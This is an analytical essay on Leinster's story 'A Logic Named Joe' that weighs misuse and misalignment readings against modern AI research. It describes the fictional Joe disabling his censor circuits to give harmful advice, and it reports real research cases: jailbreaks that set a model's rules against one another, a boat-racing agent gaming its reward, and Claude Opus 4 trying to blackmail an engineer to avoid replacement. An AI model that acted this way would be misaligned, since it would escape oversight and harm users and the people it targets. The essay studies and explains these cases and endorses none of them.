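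Leinster may have had more effect on other writers, though there is little evidence of that either. Another questioner told the Science Fiction Book Club he was surprised that so few of them followed Leinster's lead on networks, and Stallings said it surprised her too. The writer most likely to have been influenced is Fredric Brown, who co-edited the 1953 anthology that reprinted "Joe" and so must have known the story. A year later Brown published "Answer", which SF Encyclopedia gives as an early example of a story in which connecting enough machines creates a hostile mind. No one has shown that Brown took the idea from Leinster, and the two machines differ greatly, since Joe's individuality comes from a factory fault and he isn't hostile to anyone.

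## What the story shows about AI misuse and misalignment

In a 1951 summary of the story, Leinster said the machine wants to be useful but lacks discrimination, meaning the judgement to tell one kind of request from another. The story's narrator makes much the same point as a joke, saying that Joe's service plans perfect crimes, attractive meals, counterfeiting machines and new industries "with a fine impartiality".

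The story can be read as a fable of temptation, though this fits some of Joe's customers better than others. The fourteen-year-old counterfeiter had only called a friend to complain about his father when the advertisement came up on his screen. The bank president was joking. Even the narrator, who knows what Joe did, considers asking him how to stay young, a secret he thinks nobody else should have. But the man on Mason Street already had a torso in his cellar, and the Superior Man gang presumably despised everyone else before any logic offered to help.

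AI researchers now distinguish between misalignment, in which an AI system's aims differ from what its makers or users want, and misuse, in which people use a system to do harm. Leinster's summary points towards misalignment, and the temptation reading points towards misuse. Few people have applied either idea to the story.

### Who has read it as a story about AI

*AI Risk & Opportunity*, which Luke Muehlhauser posted on the forum Less Wrong as lukeprog (2012), gives a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. The timeline runs from Samuel Butler in 1863 to 1993 and includes fiction such as Karel Čapek's robot play *R.U.R.* and the novel *Colossus*. Leinster does not appear in the entries or the references. Muehlhauser called the timeline incomplete, so he may not have come across the story.

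Leinster's story would have fitted just before Muehlhauser's entry for 1947, the year of Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands". Williamson's machines have a directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", and follow it by interfering in every part of life and lobotomising people who resist. Muehlhauser cites this as an early case of "perverse instantiation", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a machine that fulfils the wording of a goal in a way nobody wanted. Leinster's story, published a year earlier, contains a small example, in which a boy asks for buried treasure and gets a bank's gold reserve. But Joe doesn't protect people at all, whereas Williamson's machines protect them far too much.

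Other writers have come close to reading the story as one about AI, but haven't developed the idea. Charlie Jane Anders wrote on Gizmodo that Joe becomes dangerous by giving people too much information, not by trying to wipe them out. The Scanalyst post lists "existential risk to civilisation due to rogue information systems" among the story's ideas without elaborating. General descriptions of the story online used to mention only its prediction of networked home computers, but some now add misalignment.

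Writers on AI and fiction usually choose other stories. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, draws on Forster's "The Machine Stops" and Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt". *Forbidden Science* (2025), a test of how AI models handle risky scientific questions, has an appendix of fiction about forbidden questions, including Asimov's computer Multivac, which lacks the data to answer, and Douglas Adams's Deep Thought, which gives an answer but not the question. Leinster's censor circuits are closer to what *Forbidden Science* tests, because they block questions whose answers somebody considers dangerous.

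Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, ranked stories by how well they matched the way AI was built, what it could do and how people used it. Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* came first, and Leinster's story is not in the top five. Joe would score badly on how AI was built, since he comes from an assembly-line accident, which is nothing like training a neural network. But Yu gave all five leading works zero for research discovery, and Joe would do very well on that measure because his service discovers a new poison and a new kind of vacuum tube.

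### The case for misuse

Almost every harmful aim in the story comes from a person. Users target wives and banks, which Joe has no wish to harm. The narrator leaves Joe switched off only because of other people, from Laurine to "all the nuts who wanna change the world", and doesn't mention anything that Joe might want.

Joe supplies knowledge, much of which these people could not have found for themselves. Many husbands in the town may already have wanted to get rid of their wives, but none of them knew how green shoe polish affects blondes. Joe helps amateurs most. A professional forger might have managed without him, but a fourteen-year-old boy could not have designed the counterfeiting device himself.

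*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, by the philosopher Raphaël Millière, discusses the same danger in large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Millière uses Bostrom's term "information hazard" for the risk that comes from spreading accurate information. GPT-4 could already retrieve and explain dangerous facts that are public but hard to find. In 2025 Millière thought it plausible that a model could one day also work out something new for a person with bad intentions. By November 2026 Yu was referring to AI agents that discover new mathematical results. A machine that finds out things no human knows is now much less fanciful than when Leinster wrote about one, although proving a theorem is different from devising a murder method.

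AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, which is the clearest contrast with Joe. The forum post *ChatGPT’s “fuzzy alignment” isn’t evidence of AGI alignment* reproduces an early exchange in which a user asks ChatGPT how to hide a dead body, a question very like the one from Mason Street. ChatGPT replies that explaining how to commit a crime would not be appropriate or ethical. According to Christian, today's models will typically also decline to help with building a bomb, extorting a coworker or committing fraud.

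The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It works roughly as follows:

1. People compare several answers that the model has given to the same prompt.
2. A second model learns from their choices to predict which answers people will prefer.
3. Further training adjusts the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly.

If the people doing the comparing prefer a refusal to a bomb recipe, the model becomes more likely to refuse.

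Leinster's logics have no safeguard beyond their censor circuits, so once Joe has blocked those, a plain question is enough to get a harmful answer. Users of modern chatbots often have to get round the model's training. Millière describes prompts that do this by setting the model's rules against one another, for instance by making a refusal look unhelpful. He argues that people resist such tricks better because they can stop and think about which rule matters more in the circumstances, whereas training gives models only shallow habits of refusing. He found that, as of 2025, models built to reason step by step had not solved the problem.

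### The case for misalignment

According to Leinster's narrator, Joe bypassed the censor circuits "because they hampered the service he figured logics should give humanity". Misuse does not explain how the answers got past those circuits, since the same people lived in the town the day before, with the same grievances, when the circuits would have stopped the answers.

That clause is the strongest evidence for the misalignment reading. No user asks Joe to remove the filters, and no criminal tampers with them. The Logics Company wants its machines to be useful within the limits of public policy, but Joe pursues usefulness and treats the limits as a fault in the system.

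Researchers have seen much simpler machines go wrong in a similar way. Christian describes a 2016 experiment in which Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, trained a program to play a boat-racing game. He rewarded it for points, expecting it to learn to race well. Instead, the boat left the course for a harbour where power-ups kept reappearing, and drove in circles collecting them.

Christian's example from family life is even closer to Joe. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths praised his daughter for sweeping up some crumbs, and she tipped them back on to the floor to sweep them up again. Joe exists to answer requests, and when he has done all he can with the ones people make, he advertises for more. The drunk on Monroe Avenue had started to punch in a different request when he saw the advertisement and changed his mind. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei chose the points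 and Griffiths gave the praise, whereas nobody set Joe a target. His wish to "work right" is only the narrator's guess.

One could also object that Joe has exactly the same goal as the company. The narrator partly agrees. He calls the new service "stuff we shoulda thought of ourselves" and regards directive advice as a slight extension of what logics already did. If he is right, the company had a design problem before Joe existed, since it built machines that would answer anything and relied entirely on a separate filter to make them safe. An ordinary logic seems safe only while that filter is on. The forum post makes a similar complaint about ChatGPT, that it seems aligned only because it avoids any question that comes near a hard case.

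Millière offers a more exact way to describe what Joe lacks. He says AI researchers have settled on three minimum standards for language models: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A helpful model carries out instructions, asks for information it needs and steers people away from badly conceived requests. Joe's service is excellent at carrying out instructions and asking for information, as when it asks whether the wife is blonde or brunette, but it never steers the husband towards a divorce instead. It is completely honest and fails only on harmlessness, which would require it to refuse a dangerous request even if the user meant no harm, as with the pinochle player and the bank president, who were both joking.

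Millière treats a model's failure to prevent misuse as a failure of alignment, so on his account the misuse and misalignment readings of the story overlap. This leaves open whose wishes the machine should serve, since Joe is closely aligned with a husband who wants his wife dead and therefore not with the wife.

The retired preacher is the strongest evidence that the story is not only about misuse. He has no criminal purpose and believes he is removing a danger to everybody's soul. A filter for criminals would probably let him through, although his broadcasting station would have done more damage than all 54 extra robberies. To stop him, a logic would have to consider what the rest of humanity wanted, and nothing in the story suggests that Joe considers anyone except the person asking.

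### Whether the answers should have been free

An obvious objection is that Joe was right about the censor circuits. The Computer History Museum notes that many people think all information should be freely accessible, while others consider some of it very dangerous.

Leinster gives the first group more support than his narrator admits. The narrator counts it among the things that went wrong that teenagers find out about sex and wives find out what their husbands have been up to, but a reader could easily count both as improvements. He also never says who decides what public policy forbids, or whether anyone can appeal. The museum points out that no single body owns the internet or can truly control what people see on it, but somebody evidently had that power over the logics before Joe took it.

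Refusing also has drawbacks. *Forbidden Science* includes a question about changing the chemical structure of China White, a form of fentanyl, to make it safer or more effective as a medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, reasoned that it should decline because an answer could help someone make illegal drugs. Grok-2, from the same year, treated the question as one about medical use. Both readings are reasonable, and a machine that always chose the cautious one would refuse to help some chemists with legitimate questions.

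But the objection is much stronger for facts than for plans. A free library would let a husband read about shoe polish, while Joe's service tells him what to buy, how to serve it and how a court will treat him afterwards. The company could have dropped this "directive" service and still let people read far more through the old "consultive" one. A patient reader can turn facts into a plan, but the change would have stopped most of Joe's customers, because they wanted results the same day.

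Personal records are an exception, because disclosing them is harmful in itself. When the narrator's wife learns that her neighbour is forty-two, the neighbour suffers even if nobody plans to use the information. The narrator's wife wants her own record hidden but reads other people's, which shows how hard it is to be consistent about privacy.

Christian discusses when a machine that cares for people may refuse them. He contrasts HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that famously refuses to let an astronaut back into his ship, with the "horrors of acquiescence" in "The Veldt", where a nursery turns children's darkening thoughts into a scene of feeding lions. The grounds he considers for refusal include the wishes of other people and the good of the person asking. The censor circuits in Leinster's story mix these two grounds. They block questions about murder for the sake of victims,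 and questions about sex for the supposed good of the children asking. The first kind of refusal is far easier to defend, and a believer in free information could accept it while wanting to abolish most of the second.

### Where the parallel fails

Joe is a single machine with a one-off fault. Nobody trained him, sold him for what he can do or knew that he existed. AI companies, by contrast, build their models on purpose, train them repeatedly and supply them to enormous numbers of people, so nobody could end a problem with one by carrying a single machine down to a cellar, as the repairman does with Joe. The story is also little help in judging what a company owes the public when it knows its product's weaknesses, because the Logics Company never finds out that its product has any.

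Joe also never gets anything wrong, so Leinster's plot concerns only the dangers of true information. Millière lists confidently making things up among the ordinary risks of language models, along with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are mistaken. If a chatbot made up a poison that didn't work, the error might save the wife, but a made-up sobering shampoo could kill the drunk.

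Logics cannot lie either, according to the narrator, who relies entirely on this at the restaurant. But he suggests early in the story that Joe may have hidden his difference during the factory tests. Muehlhauser's timeline dates the idea of an AI that conceals its growing powers and later turns on people to 1977, in Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1*. Leinster had the concealment 31 years earlier, but only in a single remark that he never developed, and his machine never turns on anyone.

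The largest difference is that Joe lets people switch him off. lukeprog quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1970 that a power switch would not be enough to control a very intelligent machine. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid and eventually replace them with robots. Joe loses a whole night of service on Sunday, which gives him good reason to take precautions if he cares only about service. Instead, he goes back to showing cartoons, and on Monday afternoon he gives a stranger his own address.

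A 2025 experiment on Claude Opus 4, another Anthropic model, went very differently. Newport's *Why Can't We Tame AI* describes how researchers had the model act as an assistant at an invented company and showed it emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers asked the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and it tried to blackmail the engineer into dropping the plan. Because they had contrived the situation, the result does not show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. In Leinster's story, Joe had similarly compromising information about the whole town and gave it to anyone who punched in a name.
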